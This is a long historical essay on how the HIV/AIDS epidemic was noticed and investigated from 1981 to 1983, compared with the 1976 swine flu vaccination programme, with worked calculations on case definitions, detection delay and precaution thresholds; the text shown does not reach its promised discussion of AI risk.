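# Early Warning Under Uncertainty: The First Years of the HIV Epidemic and What They Suggest About AI Risk

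## How a new disease is noticed, and why HIV stayed hidden

Acquired immune deficiency syndrome (AIDS) is the late stage of infection with the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV), and it usually appears years after a person catches the virus. Doctors in the United States first reported AIDS in June 1981. Researchers isolated the virus two years later, and laboratories began using a blood test nearly four years after the first report. The virus got its present name only in 1986. AIDS has since killed more than 40 million people.

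Between the first report and the test, scientists, officials, journalists and the people most at risk had to decide how to respond to a disease whose cause and eventual size nobody knew. They left an unusually full record of those decisions, which later inquiries examined. The period is therefore useful to anyone who has to weigh a warning before there is proof, including the people now arguing over risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Judging it fairly requires some biology, some understanding of how health agencies count cases, and two short calculations. It also requires a counter-example. Five years earlier, the agency that published the first AIDS cases had pressed for a national vaccination campaign against an epidemic that never came.

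### What the virus does

HIV is a retrovirus. It carries its genes as RNA, copies them into DNA inside a cell, and inserts the copy into the cell's chromosomes. Its main target is the CD4 T cell, a white blood cell that directs much of the immune response. The virus passes between people in blood, semen, vaginal and rectal fluids, and breast milk. It spreads through unprotected sex, shared needles, transfusions of infected blood and medicines made from it, and from mother to child during pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding. It does not spread through touch, shared cups or coughs.

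A few weeks after infection, many people have a fever, sore throat or rash that looks like flu and clears up. For years afterwards the body replaces CD4 cells nearly as fast as it loses them. A healthy adult has roughly 500 to 1,500 of these cells in a cubic millimetre of blood. Without treatment the number gradually falls, and below about 200 the body can no longer fight off microbes that are harmless to most people. Doctors call the resulting illnesses opportunistic infections. One of them, a rare lung infection called Pneumocystis pneumonia (PCP), was one of the first two signs of AIDS. The other was Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer seen mostly in the skin.

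Untreated adults with HIV become ill after an incubation period that averages about ten years. For nearly all of that time they look and feel well, but they can pass the virus on. A doctor who examined such a person in 1979 would have found little or nothing wrong. The illness took different forms in different patients, so a lung specialist might see one case and a dermatologist the next, and neither would have a reason to consult the other.

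### Counting cases

Health agencies find new diseases mainly through surveillance, the routine collection and analysis of disease reports. To recognize an unusual cluster of cases, they need to know how often the condition normally occurs. A handful of cases of a very rare disease can therefore raise an alarm, while several hundred extra deaths from ordinary pneumonia may go unnoticed.

Once investigators suspect a new disease, they write a case definition, the rule that decides which patients count as cases. Any such rule trades missed cases against wrongly counted ones. Suppose 10,000 people in a city see a doctor about pneumonia in a year, and 100 of them have a new disease. A broad definition might include 95 of the 100, but also 5 per cent of the other 9,900. That gives 590 cases, about five in six of them wrong. A strict definition might include only 60 of the 100 and one in a thousand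 of the others. That gives about 70 cases, about six in seven of them right, but misses 40 people who have the disease.

Investigators looking for a cause generally want a strict case definition, since wrongly counted patients blur every comparison between the sick and the well, while people planning hospital beds want a broad one. Until a test for the virus existed, any definition of AIDS had to rest on what doctors could see, which was the end stage of the infection. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks outbreaks, adopted a definition of this kind in the early 1980s. Even a perfect count would therefore have reflected infections that people had acquired years before.

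### The arithmetic of delay

How far such a count falls short depends on how fast the epidemic is growing. Suppose infections double every *d* years and everyone falls ill exactly *L* years after infection. The people who have fallen ill by today are those who had caught the virus by *L* years ago. Since then infections have doubled *L*/*d* times. So infections outnumber illnesses by

2^(*L*/*d*).

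If infections double every year and illness takes five years to appear, there are 2⁵, or 32, infected people for every person who has fallen ill. A health department that knows of 100 patients then has about 3,200 infected people in its area, 3,100 of whom feel fine. The delay also makes success hard to see, because the number of people falling ill each year would keep rising for five years even if all new infections stopped tomorrow.

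Influenza, by contrast, causes illness about two days after infection. If infections double every three days, the ratio of people infected to people who have fallen ill is about 1.6, so doctors see an outbreak at close to its true size.

Assuming a fixed delay between infection and illness makes the hidden part of the HIV epidemic look larger than it was. Some people fall ill within two or three years and others stay well for fifteen or more, and in a growing epidemic the early patients come mostly from the fast group. With yearly doubling and an average delay of ten years, the ratio would be 1,024 if everyone took exactly ten years to fall ill, but about 64 if half took five years and half took fifteen. Doubling times also lengthen as an epidemic goes on. The formula therefore shows that the hidden part can be many times the visible part, but gives a poor estimate of how many times. Researchers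 could measure the hidden part only after they had a blood test.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

An official facing a possible epidemic rarely gets to choose between proof and no proof. The choice is whether to pay for a precaution now, at some probability of harm well short of certainty. Call that probability *p*, the size of the harm *H*, the cost of the precaution *C*, and the fraction of the harm it averts *e*. Without the precaution the expected loss is *pH*. With it, the expected loss is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. The precaution is worth taking when the second figure is smaller, which works out as

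*p* > *C*/(*eH*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a precaution costs $10 million and would avert half of a $1 billion harm, the threshold is 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2 per cent. Someone who thought the harm very unlikely, with a 5 per cent chance, should still pay for the precaution.

*C* has to include any damage the precaution does, whether to health or to the credibility of whoever ordered it. The rule also compares only acting now with never acting. If waiting a few weeks would do little harm and bring real information, it can be better than either. If the harm spreads during the wait, *e* falls, and the threshold rises while the evidence is improving. If the precaution in the example could avert only a quarter of the harm, the threshold would be 4 per cent. The formula also can't be used to estimate *p*, which was the hard part in 1976 and again in 1981.

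### The swine flu affair of 1976

In January 1976, respiratory illness broke out among recruits after they returned to Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the federal health secretary commissioned afterwards, describes how the cause was investigated. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the senior Army doctor that the illness was influenza, and the doctor sent cultures to the state laboratory to settle the bet. Several held that winter's ordinary influenza strain, A/Victoria. A few, including one from a recruit who had died on 4 February, held a virus the laboratory could not identify. In mid-February the CDC identified it as swine flu.

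*Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest figures. Investigators found 13 cases, including the one death, and estimated from blood samples that about 230 recruits had caught the virus. The patients they interviewed had not been near pigs for six months, so the virus was passing from person to person. The last patient was admitted on 9 February. Between January and mid-March, surveillance in and around New Jersey confirmed A/Victoria in 301 people. Nobody ever isolated the swine strain outside the fort.

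Experts still had reasons for alarm. They believed a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and its surface proteins differed from those of the strains then circulating. Similar changes had preceded the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. According to a popular theory based on very few observations, pandemics occurred about every eleven years.

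When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent but did not tell one another, according to Neustadt and Fineberg. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point, in the progress of the disease and of the preparations, the government should stop and stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it, but he got no answer. The case against stockpiling was that a shot takes two weeks to protect, and in that time flu can cross a city and aeroplanes can carry it further. Manufacturers also faced a deadline. They grew the virus in fertilised eggs, and Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the companies were about to slaughter the roosters, after which production could not have resumed for months.

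That deadline applied only to making vaccine, not to injecting it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, nevertheless combined the two in a single "go or no go" decision in a memorandum of 13 March, which described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and set a goal of immunising 213 million people in three months. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He was presenting as certain what had been, five days earlier, an unspoken probability of 2 to 20 per cent. Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme under him, maintain that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that others raised it. The memorandum does not support this, since the death toll of 1918–19 is second on its list of facts. President Gerald Ford announced the programme before the end of the month.

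The action threshold gives a rough check on whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew. In a cost-benefit analysis published on 30 September, the day before vaccination began, Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic with no preventive effort could cost more than $6 billion. They priced the vaccine and its delivery at about a dollar a head, so a programme for 213 million people would cost about $213 million. If it averted half the harm, the threshold would be about 7 per cent. The advisers' private guesses fell on both sides of that threshold, and they might have discovered this if they had shared their numbers frankly on 10 March. At a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everybody did not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than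 59 per cent accepted. A Gallup poll a month earlier had found that 53 per cent of Americans intended to get the shot.

By July nobody had found another outbreak anywhere, even in the Southern Hemisphere, where it was winter. Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists by then felt that the odds were falling each week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, a probability given as "unknown" cannot be lowered. When a disease causes symptoms within days, months without new outbreaks are evidence against a pandemic. That evidence was not conclusive, because some virologists feared that the virus was spreading without symptoms and would erupt in the autumn, and in 1918 several months had separated the spring outbreak from the great wave.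 Officials had never agreed on how long a period without outbreaks would count as evidence.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after getting shots at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes. Millar explained that among 100,000 people aged 70 to 74, ten to twelve die on an ordinary day, so some were bound to die just after a shot. He was right about the baseline, but he should have published it before the campaign started. A real problem emerged in November, when doctors in Minnesota and then elsewhere reported vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came.

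Later reviews have supported the link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* reports that vaccinated adults had 9.5 times the risk of unvaccinated adults, or about one extra case for every 100,000 shots. That amounts to about 400 extra cases from 40 million vaccinations. The Institute of Medicine's Immunization Safety Review committee also concluded that the evidence favoured a causal relationship. In a pandemic, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this risk, as Sencer and Millar argue, but no pandemic came, so there was no benefit to offset the harm.

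Sencer and Millar still defend the choice. They write that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, and they compare the programme's direct cost of $137 million with the "astronomical" cost of a pandemic. This is the threshold argument with *C* limited to money. Neustadt and Fineberg also count the side effects, the disruption of other health work and, above all, the damage to the standing of the CDC, which reporters had until then trusted more than almost any other federal agency. They do not object to making the vaccine, but they criticise Sencer for tying its use to its manufacture. He could have made mass vaccination depend on a trigger, a response agreed in advance that takes effect when evidence reaches a stated level, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Sceptical state officials told them that, with vaccine in hand, they could have planned and vaccinated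 within two months of such an outbreak. That claim was never tested, and two months is a long time in a flu season. But Alexander had asked for something similar in March 1976, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

### Did the false alarm slow the response to AIDS?

Sencer lost his post in February 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that when the CDC next urged some new preventive measure, people would accuse it of crying wolf, and that if the agency was right, people could die because it had lost standing. In July 1981, a month after the CDC published the first AIDS cases, they finished a new introduction to their study. There they added the opposite worry, with influenza in mind, that officials might have "learned too well" from the crash programme and would meet the next unusual threat with stalemate.

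Timothy Cook, a political scientist, quotes that passage in *Notes for the Next Epidemic*, a Shorenstein Center paper written about ten years later, and argues that AIDS produced just the stalemate they had foreseen. Richard Krause, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases during both episodes, makes a similar comparison in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006). He supported mass vaccination in 1976, and critics later accused him of dithering over AIDS. He lists both responses as "perceived miscalculations", with "response too rapid" for swine flu and "response too slow" for AIDS. He adds that a later estimate, unavailable in 1976, put the Fort Dix virus's reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) at only 1.1 to 1.2, too low for a major epidemic.

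The claim that the swine flu affair made officials cautious about AIDS in 1981 is conjecture without evidence such as a memorandum, a set of minutes or a recollection in which an official gave 1976 as a reason to wait. It is plausible, because Krause was still in his post in 1981, as was William Foege, who had taken over the CDC from Sencer. But Krause lists both episodes without saying that the first made him or anyone else more cautious in the second. Cook argues from the resemblance between them, not from testimony, and looks for the causes of the slow response largely in the habits of the press.

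## Before June 1981: signs that no one had put together

Some of the first signs of AIDS that historians now list became recognizable only after researchers had a blood test and could read the virus's genes, so officials could not have acted on them earlier, whatever they had learned from swine flu. Other signs were already in hospital wards and government files, but they were scattered across different cities and offices.

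### What only later research revealed

HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus that probably crossed into people in south-eastern Cameroon early in the twentieth century and spread first in what is now Kinshasa. A blood sample taken there in 1959 contains one of the oldest known traces of it. Geneticists date its later movements by counting mutations. The virus changes at a fairly steady rate, so the more two samples differ, the longer ago they shared an ancestor. In 2016 Michael Worobey and colleagues published virus genomes from eight blood samples that gay men in New York and San Francisco had given in 1978 and 1979. These already differed so much that the virus must have been spreading in the United States for most of the decade. Worobey's team concluded that it had reached New York from the Caribbean around 1970 and San Francisco some five years later, though such dates can be off by a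 few years.

At least two people may have died of AIDS long before it had a name. Robert Rayford, a teenager from St Louis, died in 1969 after a long illness that his doctors could not explain, and the autopsy revealed Kaposi's sarcoma. In the late 1980s researchers reported antibodies to HIV in his frozen blood and tissue. But antibody tests can give false positives, and nobody has published a genetic sequence of the virus from his samples. The last of them were reportedly lost in Hurricane Katrina. If Rayford did have HIV, he probably had a strain that arrived separately and died out, since the common ancestor of the strains in the American epidemic dates from about the time of his death.

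Grethe Rask, a Danish surgeon who had worked in Zaire, died of Pneumocystis pneumonia in 1977. Her friend Ib Bygbjerg, also a doctor, suggested in 1983 that she had had AIDS. Her symptoms and the places where she had worked fit that diagnosis well, but accounts of later tests on her stored blood conflict. Her death could not have served as a warning, because hospitals see many single unexplained deaths, and most of them are not signs of a new disease.

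### Pneumonia among people who injected drugs

New York may have had many more early deaths, and some people remember noticing them. Don Des Jarlais was a researcher at a state agency that monitored the death certificates of people who injected drugs. In Blind Spot, a podcast from the History Channel and the radio station WNYC, he recalls that pneumonia deaths in this group rose fivefold in the late 1970s. He says his office noticed the rise at the time, rather than finding it by looking back in the 1980s. But the certificates listed only "pneumonia", he explains, and "we didn't look carefully enough to see it was pneumocystis".

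Two other people in the podcast have similar memories. Sister Eileen Hogan, a chaplain at the Rikers Island jail complex, wrote in her logbook in 1979 that the infirmary was very crowded. She remembers women who stayed thin in jail, where drug users normally began to gain weight within two or three weeks. Arye Rubinstein, an immunologist in the Bronx, recalls patients in 1978 and 1979 with immune deficiencies he could not explain. When he later argued that they had the same disease as the gay men in the medical journals, CDC doctors spent about half a day on his cases and left unconvinced.

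These are recollections from decades later, and the published figures support them only in part. Stoneburner, Des Jarlais and colleagues (1988) reported in *A larger spectrum of severe HIV-1-related disease in intravenous drug users* that narcotics-related deaths in New York City rose from 492 in 1981 to 1,996 in 1986. AIDS was the official cause of none of the deaths in 1981 and 905 of those in 1986. Deaths from other causes, many of them infections, more than doubled to 1,091, and the researchers concluded that HIV had probably contributed to these as well. But their data begin in 1981, so they can't confirm an earlier rise.

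Tests on stored blood give a better idea of the timing. Des Jarlais and Samuel Friedman summarised the results in a January 1987 review, now filed in the Reagan Library's *Controlling the Spread of AIDS Among IV Drug Abusers*. Every sample taken from New York drug users between 1969 and 1976 was negative for HIV. The first positive sample dated from 1978, and more than 40 per cent of those from 1980 were positive. Some drug users could plausibly have died from HIV by 1979, particularly since the virus makes ordinary bacterial pneumonia more likely well before it causes AIDS. A fivefold rise is harder to accept, because few people who caught the virus after 1976 would have been seriously ill three years later. The virus may have arrived earlier than the samples indicate, something else may have caused part of the rise, or Des Jarlais may be dating the rise a few years too early.

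Drucker and Crofts (2017), in *Are we anywhere near there yet?*, write that nobody was aware of the earliest cases among heterosexual adults and newborns. If the New Yorkers' memories are right, people were aware of the illness but could not tell that it was new. Pneumonia had always been a threat to people who injected drugs, so another death from it surprised nobody. Telling PCP from other pneumonias generally took a lung biopsy, and without one the death certificate recorded a common disease. The agency that read the certificates existed to study drug use, not to investigate infections. The city's overall death rate would not have alerted anyone either, since the CDC later reported that it had fallen steadily for at least seven years before 1982.

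National AIDS surveillance did not solve the problem either, because its case definition required a biopsy or a culture. It was January 1984 before James Curran, who ran the CDC's AIDS programme, circulated *Pneumonia Deaths*, a memorandum about a meeting on excess pneumonia deaths in New York City. In 1988 the agency's *Increase in Pneumonia Mortality Among Young Adults and the HIV Epidemic* publicly linked the rise in pneumonia deaths among younger New Yorkers to HIV in drug users.

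### The patients of early 1981

Doctors took biopsies from the men whose illnesses did raise an alarm. Between October 1980 and May 1981, doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals treated five young gay men for PCP. *First Report on What Would Be Known as AIDS* (2022) reproduces the case notes. One patient, a previously healthy 36-year-old, had been feverish, coughing and short of breath for four months. He also had oral thrush and a viral infection of the retina. Another patient died in March. The five men did not know one another.

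Michael Gottlieb, an immunologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, recognised that these illnesses belonged together. Gottlieb, Schroff and colleagues (1981) reported in *Pneumocystis Carinii Pneumonia and Mucosal Candidiasis in Previously Healthy Homosexual Men* that four of the men had the same combination of PCP, severe thrush and several viral infections. Gottlieb and Wayne Shandera, a field investigator whom the CDC had assigned to the county health department, wrote the first published medical report of AIDS, which appeared on 5 June.

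New York doctors had been seeing the same pneumonia for longer. Infectious-disease specialists from several of the city's hospitals met regularly and, by comparing notes, found 13 unexplained cases that had occurred at nine hospitals between July 1979 and April 1981. *An Outbreak of Community-Acquired Pneumocystis Carinii Pneumonia* (Masur et al., 1981), published in December, described 11 of them. All were men aged 27 to 40. Six were gay and seven used drugs; two were in both groups. Most of the hospitals had seen only one or two such patients in almost two years, too few for anyone to detect a pattern without asking colleagues elsewhere.

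Other New York doctors were finding Kaposi's sarcoma. By early July the CDC knew of 26 gay men diagnosed with it in the previous 30 months, 20 of them in New York City, according to *Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis Pneumonia Among Homosexual Men* (1981), published in the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (MMWR). None was older than 51. The CDC task force's *Epidemiologic Aspects of the Current Outbreak of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Opportunistic Infections* (1982) put the normal rate at 0.021 to 0.061 cases per 100,000 people a year. In a city of seven million that means between 4 and 11 cases in 30 months, mostly in elderly men. Twenty cases in young and middle-aged gay men was plainly abnormal, but only someone with all twenty on one list could have seen that. When the task force searched cancer registries in New York, California and Georgia, it found no increase through 1979, and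 most of the patients had fallen ill after that.

### Sandra Ford and the pentamidine requests

Sandra Ford, a drug technician at the CDC in Atlanta, was one of the first people to hear about both diseases. She worked for the Parasitic Diseases Drug Service, which imported medicines that no company sought a licence to sell because too few Americans needed them. The service stocked one of these, pentamidine, for African sleeping sickness, but doctors mostly wanted it for PCP. Since November 1967, they had been able to get it only from the CDC. A doctor would call Ford and describe the patient, and she would get approval from a CDC physician, send the drug and record the details.

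Early in 1981 Ford noticed requests for pentamidine for men with no known reason to have PCP. The usual patients were children with immune disorders and adults taking drugs that suppress immunity. Two former colleagues, Schultz and Bloch (2016), recall in her obituary, *In Memoriam*, that a New York doctor then asked for a second course of the drug because the first had failed, which had never happened before. Two weeks later another New York doctor told her about five men who had both PCP and Kaposi's sarcoma. She learned that these patients were all gay. On 28 April, at her supervisor's request, she reported her findings in a memo. Bruce Weniger, a CDC doctor at the time, later recalled that when callers told him a patient had none of the usual underlying conditions, he thought nothing of it.

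The drug service worked as an alarm, though nobody had designed it to detect epidemics, because cases scattered across hospitals and states came to one desk while the patients were still alive. Doctors also had to say why each patient needed the drug, and that mattered as much as the number of orders. Kreston says in *A Herald of the AIDS Epidemic* that Ford filled 80 to 90 orders a year, or about 21 a quarter. Accounts of her work put the number of unexplained requests at nine in the three months before the memo. Nine extra orders would have made a total of 30, and chance alone produces a quarter at least that busy about once in six years. The count alone would have given little reason to investigate.

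The unexplained requests on their own were a different matter. When the task force went back through the records, it found one such request for an adult, and a questionable one, between January 1976 and June 1980. That is one in 54 months, so the expected number in any three months is *μ* = 3/54, or about 0.056. If requests arrive independently at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of nine or more as approximately

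*e*^(−*μ*) × *μ*⁹/9! ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷,

or roughly one in 80 million billion.

That figure exaggerates how much anyone could have known. A rate estimated from a single event might be badly wrong, and the requests were not independent, since one New York doctor reportedly asked for pentamidine for five patients in April alone. But coincidence was a poor explanation even under assumptions that favour it. If the true normal rate was ten times higher and that doctor's five patients count as one event, the chance of five or more events in three months is still only about 1 in 3,600.

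The same records contained a warning months before Ford wrote her memo. The task force found nine unexplained requests between July and December 1980, when the normal rate was about one-ninth of a request per half-year. If the CDC had decided in advance to investigate whenever two such requests arrived in the same half-year, it would have started looking in 1980, and it would have expected a false alarm only about once in 90 years. But the CDC had no such rule, and nobody had worked out the normal rate. The agency missed an opportunity, but this was hardly a failing of Ford's, whose job was to supply drugs. By November 1981 the year's total had reached 42, though that includes requests from doctors who had read about the disease since June.

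The alarm also depended on luck. By then, most doctors treated PCP first with a combination of trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole, which they could get without calling Atlanta. If it had worked well in these patients, Ford would have heard about few of them. But five of the eleven men Masur and colleagues described responded poorly to it, and some patients' white blood cell counts fell while taking it. In the task force's series, 43 of 76 first episodes of PCP required pentamidine.

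Gottlieb and Shandera prepared the Los Angeles report independently of Ford's memo, but the memo gave people in Atlanta a reason to take the report seriously. Curran and Jaffe write in *AIDS: the Early Years and CDC's Response* that staff in the parasitic diseases division were already concerned about the requests from New York and California.

### The *New York Native*, 18 May 1981

Rumours had meanwhile begun to circulate among gay men in New York. Lawrence Mass, a doctor who wrote about health for the *New York Native*, a gay newspaper, heard from a friend who worked in an emergency room that gay men were in the city's intensive care units. He describes the call in an interview with King (2021), in *40 Years Later*. To find out whether a new disease was spreading among gay men, Mass asked Steve Phillips, a CDC field investigator assigned to the city's health department, about the rumours.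 The resulting article ran on page seven on 18 May, according to Burroway (2016), in *Today in History, 1981*. It was the first newspaper report on what turned out to be AIDS.

Its headline was *Disease Rumors Largely Unfounded*, and Gay City News later reprinted the text. Phillips told Mass that the city had 12 to 24 cases of PCP in a normal year, mostly in elderly people with advanced cancer, and that the organism was common and harmless to most people. He said eleven of that year's patients had no obvious immune problem. He thought a more virulent strain was possible, but that it was much more likely that something was wrong with the patients' immunity. The article reported that four of five recent patients at Bellevue Hospital were gay, but "only five or six" of the eleven. The eleven may be the men in Masur's study, since the total and the number of gay men match, although only four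 of Masur's patients had their biopsies in 1981. Burroway adds that the CDC assured Mass there was no evidence of a "gay cancer". The article mentions cancer only as the illness that most of the usual PCP patients already had.

Phillips was right that the organism was not exotic, and right to look for the explanation in the patients' immune systems. But the word "only" was a mistake. If one in ten men in the city was gay, then even if all eleven patients were men, five or more of them would be gay by chance about once in 360 times. Doctors who had heard the rumours might have asked about sexuality more often, or reported gay patients more readily. That would weaken the comparison, but the number of gay patients would still need explaining. And eleven unexplained cases by mid-May, in a city that normally had at most 24 cases of any kind in a year, were themselves evidence of something new.

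Mass had gone to the right office and printed the numbers he was given, and he had good reason not to frighten readers with a rumour. It was reasonable that day to say that nobody had shown a new disease to be spreading among gay men. But calling the rumours largely unfounded went too far, because the article's second paragraph described something that Phillips could not fully explain. Phillips worked for the same agency as Ford, who had written her memo 20 days earlier, but nothing in the article suggests that he had heard of it.

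## June 1981 to March 1983: inferring an infectious cause before the virus was found

Eighteen days after the *Native* called the rumours largely unfounded, the CDC published Gottlieb and Shandera's report on the five men in Los Angeles. Over the next 21 months investigators worked out how the disease spread and issued advice on preventing it, although nobody had yet identified a virus. They had to reason from who fell ill and who stayed well. A poison or a way of life could explain some of their best-known findings about as well as a microbe could. Most of the evidence that distinguished between these explanations came from a few dozen patients whose cases the CDC published between July 1982 and January 1983.

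### The first two reports

The doctors had submitted their draft in early May, and the bulletin's editors had shown it to CDC specialists in parasitic and sexually transmitted diseases, according to the CDC's *First Report of AIDS* (2001). The editorial note in the published version, the CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), links the illness either to "some aspect of a homosexual lifestyle" or to a disease caught through sex. Infection was therefore a possible cause from the start, but the case histories gave little evidence for it. The men had no known contacts in common and knew of no sexual partner with a similar illness. Only two reported frequent sexual contacts with various partners, while all five had used inhaled drugs.

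All five also had signs of cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common herpesvirus that can temporarily depress the immune system. The editors cited a recent survey in which 94 per cent of gay men had antibodies to CMV, against 54 per cent of heterosexual men. At that rate, five gay men picked at random would all have antibodies about 73 per cent of the time, so the antibodies were very weak evidence that CMV was involved. Active CMV was stronger evidence, because only 7 per cent of the gay men in the survey had the virus in their urine, while all five patients had had CMV disease or shed the virus within five months of their pneumonia diagnosis. But CMV also flares up when immunity fails for some other reason, and the editors rightly drew no conclusion about its role.

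The MMWR report of 3 July added the 26 men with Kaposi's sarcoma and ten more Californians with PCP. After that, nothing peculiar to Los Angeles could explain the outbreak. The report said it was "not clear if or how" the cancer and the pneumonia were related, and warned that the increase might not be confined to gay men. Yet it asked doctors to watch for these illnesses "in homosexual men", which made them more likely to find the disease in that group and to keep missing it among people who injected drugs.

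### A task force and a strict definition

That summer the CDC set up a Task Force on Kaposi's Sarcoma and Opportunistic Infections under James Curran. Curran and Jaffe recall that about 30 people worked on it and that they began by writing a case definition. A case was a person under 60 with Kaposi's sarcoma, or a person with a life-threatening opportunistic infection, provided that laboratory evidence confirmed the diagnosis and the patient had no known disease or treatment that would explain it. Strictly applied, the rule might have excluded one of the original five men, who had had Hodgkin's disease three years earlier. But requiring laboratory evidence helped guard against mistaken diagnoses, since doctors who have just read about a new disease tend to see it in too many patients.

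By the end of 1981 the task force had recorded 159 cases, and its chart of when patients had first fallen ill showed a clear rise. All but one of the patients were men, and three-quarters came from New York City or California. About half had Kaposi's sarcoma alone, 40 per cent had PCP alone and 10 per cent had both.

About 16 people had both diseases, which largely answered the question the editors had left open in July. If the cancer and the pneumonia had separate causes and struck independently among a million gay men, with about 95 cases of one and 80 of the other, the expected number of men with both would be 95 × 80/1,000,000, or about 0.008. Doctors who found one disease probably looked harder for the other, but that could hardly explain 16 cases. Something was damaging these patients' immunity, and both illnesses followed from the damage, though doctors could not tell from the count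 what the cause was.

The definition also left out the milder complaints that doctors in New York and California were seeing in many gay men, especially lymph glands that stayed swollen for no apparent reason. Donna Mildvan and her colleagues in New York described 57 such men. None counted as a case, although nearly a third of the reported Kaposi's patients had a history of the same swelling. Some doctors guessed that the swelling was a milder and much more common form of the disease. In many patients it was an earlier stage, so the official count missed people who would later meet the definition.

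### The rival explanations

CDC staff began listing possible causes at a meeting on 10 June 1981. Dennis Juranek of the parasitic diseases division recorded their ideas the next day in a CDC memorandum, *Kaposi's Sarcoma in Male Homosexuals* (1981).

One suspected cause was drugs, especially inhaled nitrites, or "poppers", which some gay men used in clubs and during sex. This was sensible, because drug use was common among the patients and the recent popularity of poppers could explain why the disease was new. But many healthy gay men also used poppers, which weakened the explanation.

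Another possibility was that repeated infections with known microbes had worn down the patients' immunity, without any new microbe being involved. Alvin Friedman-Kien, a New York dermatologist, had reported 30 gay men with Kaposi's sarcoma to the CDC, all of whom had at some point caught an intestinal amoeba. They had all taken metronidazole to treat it, so the drug also came under suspicion.

Harold Jaffe, who worked on sexually transmitted diseases at the CDC, proposed a new and more virulent strain of cytomegalovirus (CMV) as the cause. A colleague, Gordon, objected that many other patients with weakened immunity had CMV without getting Kaposi's sarcoma, and thought a combination of factors was more likely than any single organism. But doctors already knew that kidney-transplant patients had a higher risk of the cancer, which weakened the objection.

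Juranek's memorandum does not mention a wholly unknown microbe. Such a microbe would explain why the disease was new, but in June 1981 nobody had direct evidence of one, and an agent with unknown properties can explain almost anything. The idea was testable because the competing explanations differed in who should fall ill. If poppers were to blame, people who never used them should stay well. If old infections were to blame, the disease should be limited to people who had had a great many. A new microbe that spread through sex would also reach partners who had neither used poppers nor had many infections, and if it lived in blood, it would appear in people who had received blood.

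### Comparing the sick with the well

Early in 1982 Jaffe and Martha Rogers led a national CDC case-control study, a type of study that compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. It included most of the reported patients who were still alive. The study compared the 50 gay men among them with gay men who did not have the disease, matched by city, race and age. If the controls had been heterosexual men, everything more common among gay men, from CMV to poppers, would have looked like a cause. According to Curran and Jaffe, the patients tended to be much more sexually active than the controls and were more likely to have had other sexually transmitted infections.

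The matching meant that city, race and age could not account for the difference. The result also counted against any cause to which all gay men were equally exposed. But it could not show whether the cause was a new infection or an overload of old ones, because under either theory the men with the most partners would be the sickest. It also could not rule out poppers, if the most sexually active men also used the most.

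*Twenty Years of KSHV* describes how Valerie Beral, Jaffe and colleagues later concluded that Kaposi's sarcoma in AIDS patients came from a second sexually transmitted virus, which caused disease only in people whose immunity had already failed. Researchers found that virus in 1994. About 60 per cent of the patients on the CDC's list at the end of 1981 had Kaposi's sarcoma, so studies of these men were partly measuring the risk of catching two viruses instead of one, which nobody could have known at the time.

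The cluster study began when a gay man in Los Angeles told David Auerbach, the CDC's field investigator there, that some of the local patients might have had sex with one another. Auerbach and William Darrow, from the task force, followed this up, and the CDC published the results in June 1982 in *A Cluster of Kaposi's Sarcoma and Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia*. Southern California then had 19 reported cases. The investigators interviewed the eight surviving patients and close friends of seven who had died, and learned about the sexual partners of 13 patients. Nine of these 13 had had sex with another patient within five years of falling ill. Three developed Kaposi's sarcoma 9, 13 and 22 months after sex with someone who already had its symptoms. Two of the nine had the same partner, a patient from outside California whom journalists later wrongly called "Patient Zero".

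The CDC's editors called the probability that these links arose by chance "remote", assuming that Los Angeles County had between 185,000 and 415,000 gay men and that each had 13.5 to 50 partners a year. The figures most favourable to chance are 185,000 men and 50 partners a year, which would give a patient 250 partners in five years. The probability that at least one of them was among the county's other 16 patients would then be about 250 × 16/185,000, or 2 per cent. Yet seven of the eleven county patients with known partners had at least one partner among the other patients.

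That calculation assumes that men chose partners at random from the whole county, which of course they did not. Very sexually active men met one another in the same few places. If the patients' partners came from a circle of *N* men, the probability of a link would be

1 − *e*^(−250 × 16/*N*).

With *N* at 4,000 this comes to 63 per cent, or about seven in eleven, so chance would account for the whole cluster. There was some evidence of such a circle. Two of the patients without a known link had met at least 80 per cent of their anonymous partners in bathhouses that other patients often visited. But men with hundreds of partners could not have named most of them, so the investigators must have missed links. The circle would therefore have had to be smaller than 4,000 for chance to produce the links they found.

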